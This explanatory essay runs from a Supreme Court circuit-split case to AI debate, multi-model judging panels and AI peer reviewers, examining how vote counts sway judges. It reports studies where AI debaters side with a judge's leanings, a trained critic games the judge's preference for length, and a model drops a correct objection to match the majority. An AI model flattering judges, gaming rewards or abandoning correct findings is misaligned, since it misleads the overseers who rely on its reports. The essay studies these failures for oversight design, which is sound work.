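In 2015, a bankruptcy court ordered Coney Island Auto Parts to pay about $50,000 in unpaid invoices after the company failed to answer the claim. The other side had mailed the papers to the company without naming an officer, though the rules require naming one. The company knew of the judgment by April 2016, when the bankruptcy trustee wrote to its chief executive, but it didn't ask a court to cancel the judgment until 2021, after the trustee had tried to collect from its bank account. It argued that the faulty delivery made the judgment void. A federal rule requires parties to make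 such requests "within a reasonable time", but many courts had held that this limit doesn't apply to void judgments.

A Sixth Circuit panel held 2–1 in *In re Vista-Pro Auto., LLC* (2024) that the limit applies. It acknowledged that its holding appeared to depart from the majority view.

Counts of that majority vary. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Burton v. Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited Inc* counts six circuits, along with the leading treatise. The Supreme Court later named seven. The law firm Krieg DeVault's *Time Limit for Vacating Void Judgments?* puts the split at 11 to 1. In its petition's question, as the U.S. Supreme Court published it, Coney Island claimed that every other circuit was in the majority and called the Sixth "the sole outlier".

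The larger counts leave out differences within the majority. As the Sixth Circuit pointed out, the Second Circuit had once upheld a ruling that such a request came too late because the party could have raised the point in an earlier motion. The Fifth Circuit had suggested that delay might matter in extraordinary circumstances. Adding the treatise may also count some rulings twice, since treatises summarise court decisions.

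The courts on the list had also read one another's opinions. In 2000 the Third Circuit accepted that the rule's wording required a reasonable time, but rejected that reading because courts elsewhere had ruled otherwise. A ruling like that makes the list longer but adds hardly any independent evidence about what the rule means.

A long list can grow this way even if every court behaves sensibly. Suppose each court, reading a rule by itself, has a 70% chance of getting it right, which is odds of about 2.33 to 1. If the first two courts independently agree, the odds that they are right are 2.33², or about 5.4 to 1. A third court that reads the rule the other way should still think the first two are probably right, by 2.3 to 1, so it joins them whatever its own reading. Every later court does the same. After seven rulings the list looks overwhelming, but the odds are still 5.4 to 1, or an 84%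 chance. If all seven courts had reached the same reading independently, the odds would be about 376 to 1.

The real circuits probably fell between these extremes. The Sixth Circuit wasn't fully independent either, because its own 2003 ruling bound the panel, though the panel also defended that ruling from the text.

In *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the Sixth Circuit. Coney Island's lawyer had opened oral argument by saying that courts had "routinely" cancelled void judgments without reference to any deadline. The justices found no historical consensus, and held that the rule's text and structure take priority over past practice anyway. The majority circuits had reasoned that a void judgment is a legal nullity, which time can't make enforceable. The Court replied that time doesn't cure most other legal errors either,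 yet the law still sets deadlines for challenging them.

Baude's point explains why the long list of courts had so little influence. The justices thought the wording was decisive, and some of the courts on the list had admitted that it was against them. To a judge who goes by the text, those admissions were closer to evidence for the Sixth Circuit's position.

The split did help Coney Island get a hearing. The company emphasised it in its petition, as SCOTUSblog reported, and the Supreme Court took the case to resolve it. Counting makes sense at that stage, because a split means the same federal rule has different effects in different regions, whichever side is right. But one case can't show how often the lone circuit wins, and Krieg DeVault called this result surprising.

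A judge handed a list like this can ask which courts analyzed the question themselves and which mainly cited the others. That takes longer than counting courts, but the opinions are public, so the opposing lawyer can do much of this checking.

### The opponent and the duty to disclose

Courts rely on opponents to check arguments far more than conferences do. An author can write privately to an area chair, and the critical reviewer may never see the letter. In an appeal, the other side normally receives the brief and can file its own. *Brief for Respondent* (Young, Blatt and colleagues, 2025) presented the trustee's side to the Supreme Court, so Coney Island could not rely on simply calling the Sixth Circuit an outlier. An opponent has a reason to look for missing cases and weak citations, and a chance to show them to the judge.

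Lawyers must also disclose some of the law against them. Under Rule 3.3(a)(2) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt in their own versions, a lawyer may not knowingly leave out legal authority that comes from the controlling jurisdiction and is directly adverse to the client, if the other side hasn't disclosed it. This protects the judge when the opponent is careless or has no lawyer.

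However, the duty covers only legal authority that the lawyer knows about and that comes from the controlling jurisdiction. A lawyer in the Sixth Circuit who relied on that court's ruling would have had no duty under this rule to mention that seven other circuits disagreed. The duty also does not require lawyers to disclose weak points in a client's evidence.

Lawyers can also disagree about what counts as "directly adverse." In 2022 the Supreme Court had written that all requests under this rule must come within a reasonable time, but that case wasn't about a void judgment, so a lawyer for Coney Island could have argued that it wasn't directly adverse. The Sixth Circuit's 2003 ruling did concern an allegedly void judgment, but the alleged defect was that the court lacked power over that type of case, not over the defendant. Coney Island argued that the difference mattered, and the dissenting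 judge agreed.

The rule doesn't stop a lawyer from padding a list of agreeing courts either. A lawyer can comply with it by citing eleven courts accurately, even if nine of them were following the other two. The opponent has to expose that, and sometimes there isn't one. For example, the bankruptcy court entered its original judgment against Coney Island after hearing only from the side seeking the money.

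## AI debate before a judge who sees a vote count

In judge-mediated debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and each can tell the judge what is wrong with the other's claims, just as a lawyer in an appeal can check and challenge the other side's list of agreeing courts. This ought to protect the judge against unfair attacks on a lone dissenter, one-sided quotations and empty claims of consensus. But whoever runs the debate may also show the judge how a panel of reviewers or models voted, and a judge who relies on that count may side with the majority even after hearing a good rebuttal.

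### Why debate should favour the truth

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to oversee AI systems in 2018. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, describe its core assumption as the idea that it is "harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie". For debate to correct a misleading argument, three things have to happen:

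1. The opponent notices the misleading move and shows the judge what is wrong with it.
2. The judge can follow the explanation.
3. The judge changes the verdict because of it.

Two debaters built from the same model may share a blind spot and both miss a mistake. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) worry more that a human judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie when both are beyond the judge's understanding.

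The third step doesn't always follow from the second, because a judge can fully understand an objection and still think that the people who voted the other way must have had an answer to it. Sometimes that is reasonable, but it also means a dishonest debater no longer has to defend the argument and only has to keep the judge thinking about who agrees with it.

### One exchange about a disputed proof

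Suppose the main proof in the running example relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. This time the judge sees a vote on whether the proof is complete. Three reviewers say yes, and one correctly says no.

The debater defending the paper points out that three specialists accept the proof and that the formula gives primes for 0, 1, 2 and 3 (41, 43, 47 and 53), and suggests that the critical reviewer made an arithmetic error. The opponent replies that the critic named a specific case, n = 40, where the formula gives 1,600 + 40 + 41 = 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The formula gives primes for every n from 0 to 39, so reviewers who tried a few small numbers would have missed the exception.

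The opponent has exposed the unfair dismissal, and following the reply takes only multiplication. Whether the reply changes the verdict depends on how the judge uses it. Suppose the proof was equally likely to be complete or incomplete before the vote, and each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time. Each vote that the proof is complete then multiplies the odds of completeness by 4, and each vote against divides them by 4, so a 3–1 vote in favor makes the odds 16 to 1.

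A judge who gives the reply the same weight as one reviewer's opinion lowers the odds to 4 to 1 and still rules for the paper. If the judge also counts the other debater's opinion, the two cancel and the odds return to 16 to 1. A judge who multiplies 41 by 41 knows that the claim is false regardless of the vote count.

Most objections are harder to check than that. Suppose the judge checks the objection, finds it correct, and expects such checks to be right 95% of the time. This multiplies the odds against the proof by 19, only just enough to outweigh the vote. If nine AI models had voted 8–1 for the proof and the judge treated them as independent, the odds in its favour would be 4⁷, or 16,384 to 1, and the judge should conclude that the check was wrong. But if the models' errors are as similar as those in Kohli's study, their nine votes count as only about two independent ones. Reducing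 the seven-vote lead in the same proportion leaves about 1.6 votes, or odds of 8.6 to 1 for the proof, which the check outweighs.

A judge who overestimates how independent the raters are can understand a correct objection and still reject it, without making any other mistake. An opponent facing such a judge should challenge the vote count as well as the claim. If the three supporters all stopped at n = 10, they ran much the same test three times, and their votes provide no evidence about n = 40.

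No experiment found so far has given debate judges the same arguments both with and without a vote count. The evidence on the third premise comes from judges who had some reason other than a vote count not to act on what they heard.

### Judges who check the critic and judges who quote it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment in which one AI model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone, an arrangement researchers call *consultancy*.

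The first column of figures below shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones. The other two show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked something out for itself instead of repeating the debaters.

| Debater and judge | Change from adding a critic | Judge checked, proposer alone | Judge checked, with critic |
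|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three judges a lot, although the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. These three improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. The other two judges had no measurable gain, and they checked much less after a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues say these two treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise, much like the judge above who counts the opponent's reply as one more vote.

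This evidence for the third premise is suggestive, but it doesn't test the premise cleanly. In the same two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it could offer little help even to a judge who did check. With only five pairs, and both conditions failing together, we can't tell which mattered more. The successful judges also ended up within three points of their critic's own score, so they may partly have been deferring to a better-informed critic, which helps only when the critic is right.

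Argument after the opening statements made almost no difference. Among the pairs that benefited, judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time as judges who read the whole debate.

### What a verified quotation proves

Earlier debate experiments gave the judge less to check. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters argued about a text the judge could not read. They could quote from it, and software confirmed that the quoted words appeared there. Debate beat consultancy in both studies. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can see the text, which suggests that debaters helped partly by finding the relevant passages.

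A vote count would pass the same kind of check. Software could confirm that three of four reviewers accepted the proof and that one called it "convincing", but the opponent would have to tell the judge that none of them had tried n = 40.

### People who start with the wrong answer

Judges may also ignore a good argument because they already hold an opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate could overcome this. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, and people chose again.

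Among people who judged such a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who heard a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong statement half the time, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. So people sometimes abandon a belief because of a debate. But the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and some of its 16-point rise may be a drift back towards 50%. An accuracy of 57.6% is also unimpressive for a method of overseeing advanced AI.

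Groups did better. Carro and colleagues sorted their participants into groups afterwards and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. In a separate experiment, real groups talked for up to ten minutes after the debate, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

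Averaging helped here because everyone voted after hearing both sides. In the proof example, however, the reviewers voted before anyone mentioned n = 40. A judge should give much more weight to a majority that has heard the objection than to one that hasn't.

The results for AI judges were mixed, and less clear-cut than the paper's title implies. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate could add little. When the models were prompted to hold a true or false belief about the topic, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed. The judges were also told to revise the belief if they heard strong enough reasons, so these results partly measure how each model balances the two instructions.

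### People who know the adviser is usually right

The closest human parallel to a judge who sees a vote count is a judge who knows an adviser has a good record. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time, but not always. Each person answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, then questioned the model and answered again. The model's own answers were right on exactly three of the four.

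On average, people gave the model's answer a 53% chance of being right before the conversation and 81% after it. They moved towards its wrong answers too, but only about half as far as towards its right ones. They ended up 71% accurate, slightly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. They moved less towards the model's answer than the others did and were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned the second comparison. Overall, these participants were not clearly more accurate. Reading both sides seems to have weakened deference, as debate requires, but when an adviser is right three times out of four, weaker deference also raises the risk of rejecting correct answers.

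### Debaters who take the judge's side

Some forms of debate let debaters choose which answer to defend. Carro and colleagues (2025) first identified four models' positions on 145 moral and other contentious questions. They then described a judge with the opposite leanings and asked each model to choose which position to argue. The models often switched to the position that matched the judge's leanings, but rarely switched when given no information about the judge.

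A debater who knows that the judge has seen a lopsided vote count would probably defend the majority. If both debaters can choose their positions, the dissenter may have no advocate. Assigning the positions prevents this but creates a smaller problem, because a debater told to defend a dissenter it disagrees with may do it badly. All four models won more often when they argued for the position they had originally favoured.

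Training could make debaters more skilled at exploiting the count. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it for convincing a weaker judge. The reward was the average of eight verdicts from that judge. With no opponent, the model learned to convince the judge more often while its answers got worse. With a critic, played by the same model, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one.

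When Kenton and colleagues let the critic write as much as it liked, it learned to win almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so they had to limit its replies to 150 words. Their judge saw no outside votes. If it had seen votes and relied on them, training would presumably have rewarded debaters for mentioning the votes, just as it rewarded long answers.

Jiang and colleagues had two models that began with different answers look for the point that caused their disagreement, and let each adopt the other's answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. This supports deferring to agreement between capable models. But their analysis assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer that both models agree on. If the model with the wrong answer persuades the one with the right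 answer, no opponent remains to point out the error to the judge. They also assume that the models are honestly trying to find the answer, but a model trying to persuade the judge may not be.

### Seven judges who see one another's votes

In multi-agent discussion, the raters are the judges, and each sees the others' votes before the final count. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured how this affects disagreement. Seven AI models from seven companies judged whether 600 computer programs were correct, and Shu ran a full set of tests on each program to determine the right answer. The models first voted without seeing one another's verdicts. In each of three further rounds, every model received the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again.

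One round of this removed nearly all the disagreement, raising the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%. After three rounds it was 99.3%. The majority was right 91.8% of the time at the start and 92.4% at the end, a difference of two programs. Of the votes that changed in the first round, 96.3% moved towards the majority the model had seen.

The figures for unanimity and accuracy cover 291 programs, and the 96.3% comes from a larger set of 323. Both sets were easier than average because Shu had to drop any program on which a model failed to give a readable verdict, and those were mostly programs that had split the panel. In the full set, only 25% of the blind votes were unanimous. One model caused most of the failures. Without it on the panel, the result was much the same, and unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3%.

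Discussion barely changed the panel's majority verdicts on which programs were correct, but it removed the dissent that had flagged many of the errors. Before discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the panel was wrong about 22, all unanimously. In one case, a model that had found a real bug withdrew its objection on the grounds that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

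Shu's control experiments used 280 programs and varied what each model saw before its second vote. The results suggest that something other than conformity caused most of this.

| What the models saw before voting again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| First, blind vote | 43.2% |
| A request to take a second careful look, with no other votes | 83.6% |
| Random votes with stock reasons | 78.2% |
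| The other models' real votes, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The other models' real votes, with reasons | 93.9% |

A second look alone produced 79.6% of the rise in agreement. Seeing the real votes added 6 points, and seeing the reasons added another 4.3. Most of the disagreement would have vanished even if the models had never heard from one another. On the second look, the models may have dropped their more doubtful objections to programs that were usually correct, but the experiment doesn't show why agreement rose.

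The displayed votes affected the direction of the changes more than their number. About one vote in nine changed in every version of the experiment, but even when the displayed votes were random, 89.5% of the changes went towards the random majority. A persuader who can choose or fake the votes that raters see may therefore be able to steer raters who would have wavered anyway. Good reasons may also count for more than this experiment suggests, since 400 characters leaves little room to argue about a bug.

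### When discussion helps

Other panels have gained much more from discussion. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested teams, usually of three models, on logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. After discussion, the share of puzzles solved completely rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four characters and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. These teams began with far more mistakes to correct than Shu's panel, which was already right about 92% of the time.

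Models still tended to stay with the majority. A model that began a round in a correct majority ended it correct more than 97% of the time. When the majority it began in was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended correct 34.4% of the time, GPT-5-mini 30.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one team, only 3.6%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure. Inability may explain some of it, since a weak model that got a puzzle wrong alone might get it wrong again however the others had voted.

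The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues also put AI judges into panels after they read a debate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time during discussion, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges gave way, and the panel's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

When the panel didn't have to agree, minority judges whose prompt had given them the true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those given the false belief switched to it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models the pattern reversed, with 18.7% abandoning the correct answer and 25.8% switching to it. Discussion also raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. But the mixed panels also gave each judge a different personality, so the benefit may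 not come from using different models.

Mixing different models doesn't guarantee better results either. Laddha and colleagues found that every discussion they tried did worse than its strongest member alone, by 0.69 to 3.29 percentage points. Their best voting panel barely improved on the best single judge.

### When one vote should beat two

If a panel is still split after discussion, someone has to decide whether to trust the majority. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions and discuss them for two rounds. The panel ended with a 2–1 split on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of them (25.5%). That share ranged from 14.0% on questions about pronoun reference to 47.0% on common-sense questions.

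An arbiter that overrules the majority improves the panel's accuracy only if more than half of its overrulings are correct. He and colleagues first tried GPT-4o, which read the whole discussion and was told to go by the quality of the reasoning, not the number of votes. It overruled the majority correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, so the panel would have done better without it. GPT-4o had some ability to spot a correct minority, since 42.7% of its overrulings were correct, well above the 25.5% expected if it had picked split votes at random. It overruled about as often as it should have, but too often on the wrong questions.

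A small statistical classifier was then trained on features of the discussion, such as whether the minority kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how far the other models endorsed its reasoning. The classifier overruled the majority only 48 times and was right in 39 of those cases. This raised accuracy over all the questions by 1.71 percentage points, but in another 136 cases a correct minority was still outvoted.

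The gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because He and colleagues set the classifier's confidence threshold separately for each set of questions, using the same predictions on which they scored it. The best single threshold for all the questions gave a gain of 1.08 points. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer arbiter might do better. The lesson for judges resembles Meehl's warning about broken legs. An arbiter can notice real exceptions and still do harm by treating too many cases as exceptions.

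### Design rules and what they cost

Whoever runs a panel should save each rater's first vote before the rater sees any other votes or reconsiders the case. In Shu's test, at least one rater dissented in two-thirds of the panel's errors in the blind vote, but in none of its errors after three rounds. Hiding the other votes is not enough if the organiser then asks everyone to reconsider and keeps only the second answer. Saving the first votes adds little work, because the panel can still discuss the case afterwards. Acting on the disagreement takes more work, because 75% of the full set of blind votes were not unanimous, and somebody would have to decide which of those cases deserve a closer look.

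External checks should also come before discussion. Shu tested this by running a fifth of each program's tests and replacing one model's vote with the result. With seven voters, one replacement can change the outcome only if the vote is 4–3. Before discussion, 10 of the 291 programs had a 4–3 vote, and the check corrected the verdict on two of them. After one round, only two programs had a 4–3 vote, and the check changed neither verdict. The method requires running tests for an average gain of only 0.39 percentage points, and many questions have no test to run. An organiser could let a failed test overrule the whole panel, which would make the timing less important, but only if the test is reliable.

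The evidence suggests that a debate judge should write down a verdict before seeing the tally, though nobody seems to have tested this. The judge would decide whether 1,681 is prime, for example, before learning how many reviewers thought so. Hiding the count removes a useful guide, because the majority was right about three times in four in He and colleagues' split votes. The judge could see the count afterwards and give a second verdict, much as Guerra and colleagues suggest for LLM judges. If the two verdicts differ, somebody should check the objection itself.

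The rule that dissent be recorded is also inferred. Under it, the judge would read the objection in the dissenter's own words and have to state whether it holds. The classifier's success suggests that the record of a discussion contains useful signs that a minority is correct, but a judge may not use them well. GPT-4o had the full record and did not. The judge would also spend more time reading, much of it on mistaken objections.

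A debater who quotes or dismisses a rater should expect a reply of equal length, which the judge reads alongside the original remark. This is an inference. The reply should not just come last, because in the 2025 experiments by Carro and colleagues the judge favoured whoever spoke second in nearly every pairing of models. The extra reading may not help. Later rounds of argument changed hardly any verdicts in work by Elasky and colleagues, although their debaters had no raters to quote. Equal length also requires a word limit, which can hurt the honest side more. A debater can show in one line that 1,681 is 41 × 41, but may need far more than 150 words to explain a subtler gap that another debater has dismissed in a sentence.

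## AI reviewers and AI summaries of reviews

In peer review, an AI model can write a review of the paper, summarise the human reviews for the area chair, or recommend a decision. AI models already write reviews on a large scale. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI-26, a major AI conference, attached an AI-written review to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers and showed it to the area chairs and senior committee members who decided on the papers.

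Whether a model gets the reviewers' scores depends on its job. A model that reviews a paper needs only the paper, so it gets other reviewers' scores only if someone passes them on, for example when it updates its review after the rebuttal. A model that summarises reviews usually gets the scores with the text, unless someone removes them, and the chair then reads the summary next to the same scores. A model that recommends a decision normally gets everything the chair would get, so it is acting as a judge and can defer to the average just as a hurried chair can.

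### A low score left in the prompt

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how seeing an earlier score for a text affects a model's rating of it. They set 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight other models scored these answers from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

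Some prompts gave the models only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. Others added a note that the answer was a revision. In the condition most relevant here, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The experimenters had drawn that score at random from between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the answer, but they didn't tell the models this. Of 192,000 attempted ratings, 185,271 were valid.

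| Model | Change in mean rating | Change in share of answers passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower ratings when they saw the prior score and attempt number, although Llama-3.3-70B's ratings barely fell. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. Its pass rate rose, but this could be chance. Yet the same model marked answers down heavily in the experiment by Xu, Li and colleagues when told in a note that most reviewers disliked them, so a model that ignores one kind of cue may still respond to another.

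The effect was weakest for code review, where the average fall was 0.05 points, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of task. Models may rely less on an earlier opinion when they can check the work themselves, but this is a guess, because there were only five code tasks and no test of this explanation.

A judge who hears that someone else failed an answer has some reason to mark it lower, so lower ratings alone don't prove that the models were unreasonable. But a sensible judge would react more strongly to a prior score of 1 than to one of 3.9. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 lowered its average rating from 5.00 to about 4.36, almost regardless of the prior score. On one summarising task, however, its rating changed by about 0.27 points for each point of the prior score.

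The experiment can't isolate the effect of the prior score. The prompt that included it also had an attempt number and a different layout, and a fourth attempt may look like poor work whatever its score. Telling GPT-4.1 that the answer was a revision lowered its average rating on the creative writing task to 4.80, which accounts for part of the fall. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these causes would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number. Their prior scores were also all below the pass mark, so they don't show whether a high score would raise ratings, which is the effect an author would want. The models they tested are no longer new, and the latest ones, which largely resisted claimed majorities in tests by Lukassen and colleagues, may resist prior scores too.

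Telling the model to ignore the earlier score did not reliably help. On the summarising task, GPT-4.1's rating fell by 0.46 points with an explicit warning to disregard prior scores and 0.43 without it. Asking for a step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better for sorting messages from a company's compliance system into three categories. GPT-4.1 classified 76.3% of 219 messages correctly when it saw no earlier label and 68.5% when it saw a wrong one, but with the warning it classified 74.4% correctly either way. An organiser would have to test a warning on the exact task and model in use. Where the model doesn't need the score, leaving it out of the prompt is simpler.

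### When the score changes the reasons

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, found that supplying a score can change a reviewer's written reasons as well as its rating. This matters because an area chair might accept a rating that relies on other people's scores if the reasons were independent.

The study used 98 health papers that a British university was considering for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research. Two to four specialists had scored each paper from 1 to 4 and written reports. Three AI models then reviewed the same papers, with and without a suggested score.

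When Preiss and Yang suggested each score from 1 to 4 in turn, the model's final score matched the suggestion in 31.89% of cases. A model that ignored the suggestions would have matched them 25% of the time, so outright copying was rare. The correlation between suggested and final scores was 0.32, which indicates a moderate influence.

In another test, the suggested score was the specialists' own average, rounded to a whole number. This made the models more accurate in every reported setting. The largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, matched the specialists on 84% of papers, up from 64%. So a visible average can improve an AI review when the average is good, as the weighting model predicts.

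The text of the reviews also changed. When the suggestion corrected a rating that had been too low, the review usually gained praise and lost criticism, more so than when the rating stayed too low. When it corrected a rating that had been too high, the review put less emphasis on the paper's novelty. A chair who reads such a review will find reasons that fit the score, but the score may have prompted some of them.

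The models were much better at reproducing the specialists' praise than their criticism. For each point a specialist made, Preiss and Yang gave a review 1 if it covered the point, 0.5 if it partly covered it and 0 if it missed it. The averages were 0.76 to 0.79 for points that raised a score and 0.20 to 0.24 for points that lowered one. Criticisms of a paper's practical impact or its methods scored lowest, at 0.10 to 0.16.

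The first pair of figures covers papers the models had underrated, and the second covers papers they had overrated. This difference doesn't easily explain the gap. If models are likely to have missed the faults of papers they overrated, they should also have missed the strengths of papers they underrated, and they mostly hadn't. The comparison has other weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. Another AI model matched the points, and the university had put these papers forward as good ones, so there were few very poor papers to criticise.

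### Selective quotation without a persuader

Suppose an AI model summarises the reviews of the paper rated 3, 6, 6 and 8 like this: "Reviewers praised the elegant idea, thorough experiments and important results. One reviewer questioned the proof." The summary mentions only one of the two reviewers who doubt the proof, so it has the same fault as the authors' letter in the earlier example.

If a model picks up praise more reliably than criticism, its summaries will make the reviews look more favourable than they are, even if every sentence is accurate and nobody intended the bias. Suppose it keeps 80% of favourable points and half of unfavourable ones. Reviews with ten points of each kind then become a summary with, on average, eight favourable points and five unfavourable ones. If two of the criticisms are doubts about a paper's proof, and the model keeps or drops each criticism independently,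 both doubts will appear in only a quarter of summaries.

These rates are invented, and milder than the ones Preiss and Yang found. Their models had to find a paper's faults for themselves, whereas a summariser is given the reviewers' objections and will probably miss fewer. Someone therefore still needs to test whether summaries of reviews are as lopsided as the reviews in that study.

An accidental omission may mislead a chair more than a deliberate one. A sceptical chair knows what the authors want and can take their silence about the proof as a bad sign. The summariser has no stake in the decision, so the chair has no obvious reason to wonder what it left out. The omission also helps the authors, who don't have to write anything that could annoy a reviewer.

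If the model was given the mean of 5.75 and fitted its summary to that number, the chair could also count the ratings twice, through the mean and again through the summary.

### When a model recommends the decision

An early experiment with GPT-4o shows how much one reviewer's verdict can matter to a model that recommends decisions. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 508 papers that ICLR had accepted in 2024, each with its reviews and rebuttal. They changed one thing at a time and compared the overall scores, on a scale of 1 to 10. One change turned a reviewer's positive recommendation into a strong rejection.

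| What the prompt asked for | Change in score after the strong rejection |
|---|---|
| An overall score only | −1.65 |
| A meta-review with brief reasons | −0.58 |
| Separate scores for each quality of the paper | −0.01 |

The last prompt isn't much use as a fix, because under it GPT-4o's score hardly changed in response to anything, including a hostile verdict. Removing essential technical details from the paper, inserting false criticisms and deleting the authors' answers to major concerns each changed the score by less than 0.1.

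Under all three prompts, every change except the strong rejection raised the average score, including changes that should have lowered it. Li and colleagues think GPT-4o may score hostile or false criticism as thoroughness, but that wouldn't explain why damaging the paper or the rebuttal also raised scores. GPT-4o also wrote the altered passages, so it may have scored them higher because they were its own prose. If so, that preference offset part of the strong rejection's effect, which was actually larger than 1.65 points.

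A blunt verdict was more effective than false criticisms at pushing this model toward rejecting a paper. When the prompt asked only for an overall score, false criticisms raised the score by 0.27 points.

In newer tests too, whoever writes the prompt can make the same model lenient or severe. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested how well models judge whether research proposals are sound. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B recognised 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak and all of those they considered strong. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the strong ones.

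Records from real conferences suggest that chairs who use AI don't simply let it decide. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used word frequencies to estimate which reviews and meta-reviews had AI help. When reviewer scores were equal, AI-assisted meta-reviews were more likely to recommend acceptance than those written by people alone, while meta-reviews written entirely by AI were harsher. If chairs were copying the model's verdict, the assisted meta-reviews should have been harsher too. The comparison doesn't show that AI help made chairs more generous, because they choose when to use AI and may use it more on papers they already plan to accept, where the letter is easier to delegate.

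### How a small shift becomes a rejection

How much a bias affects decisions depends on how the conference derives them from ratings, and a finely graded score can be surprisingly fragile. Leysen and colleagues showed this while studying whether AI reviewers give lower scores to papers that disclose AI use.

Researchers took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and replaced only the statement in which authors disclose how they used AI. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews of the resulting versions. None showed a significant penalty for a statement that AI had helped with writing, coding or research. Three showed one for a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six did for a statement that AI had done everything.

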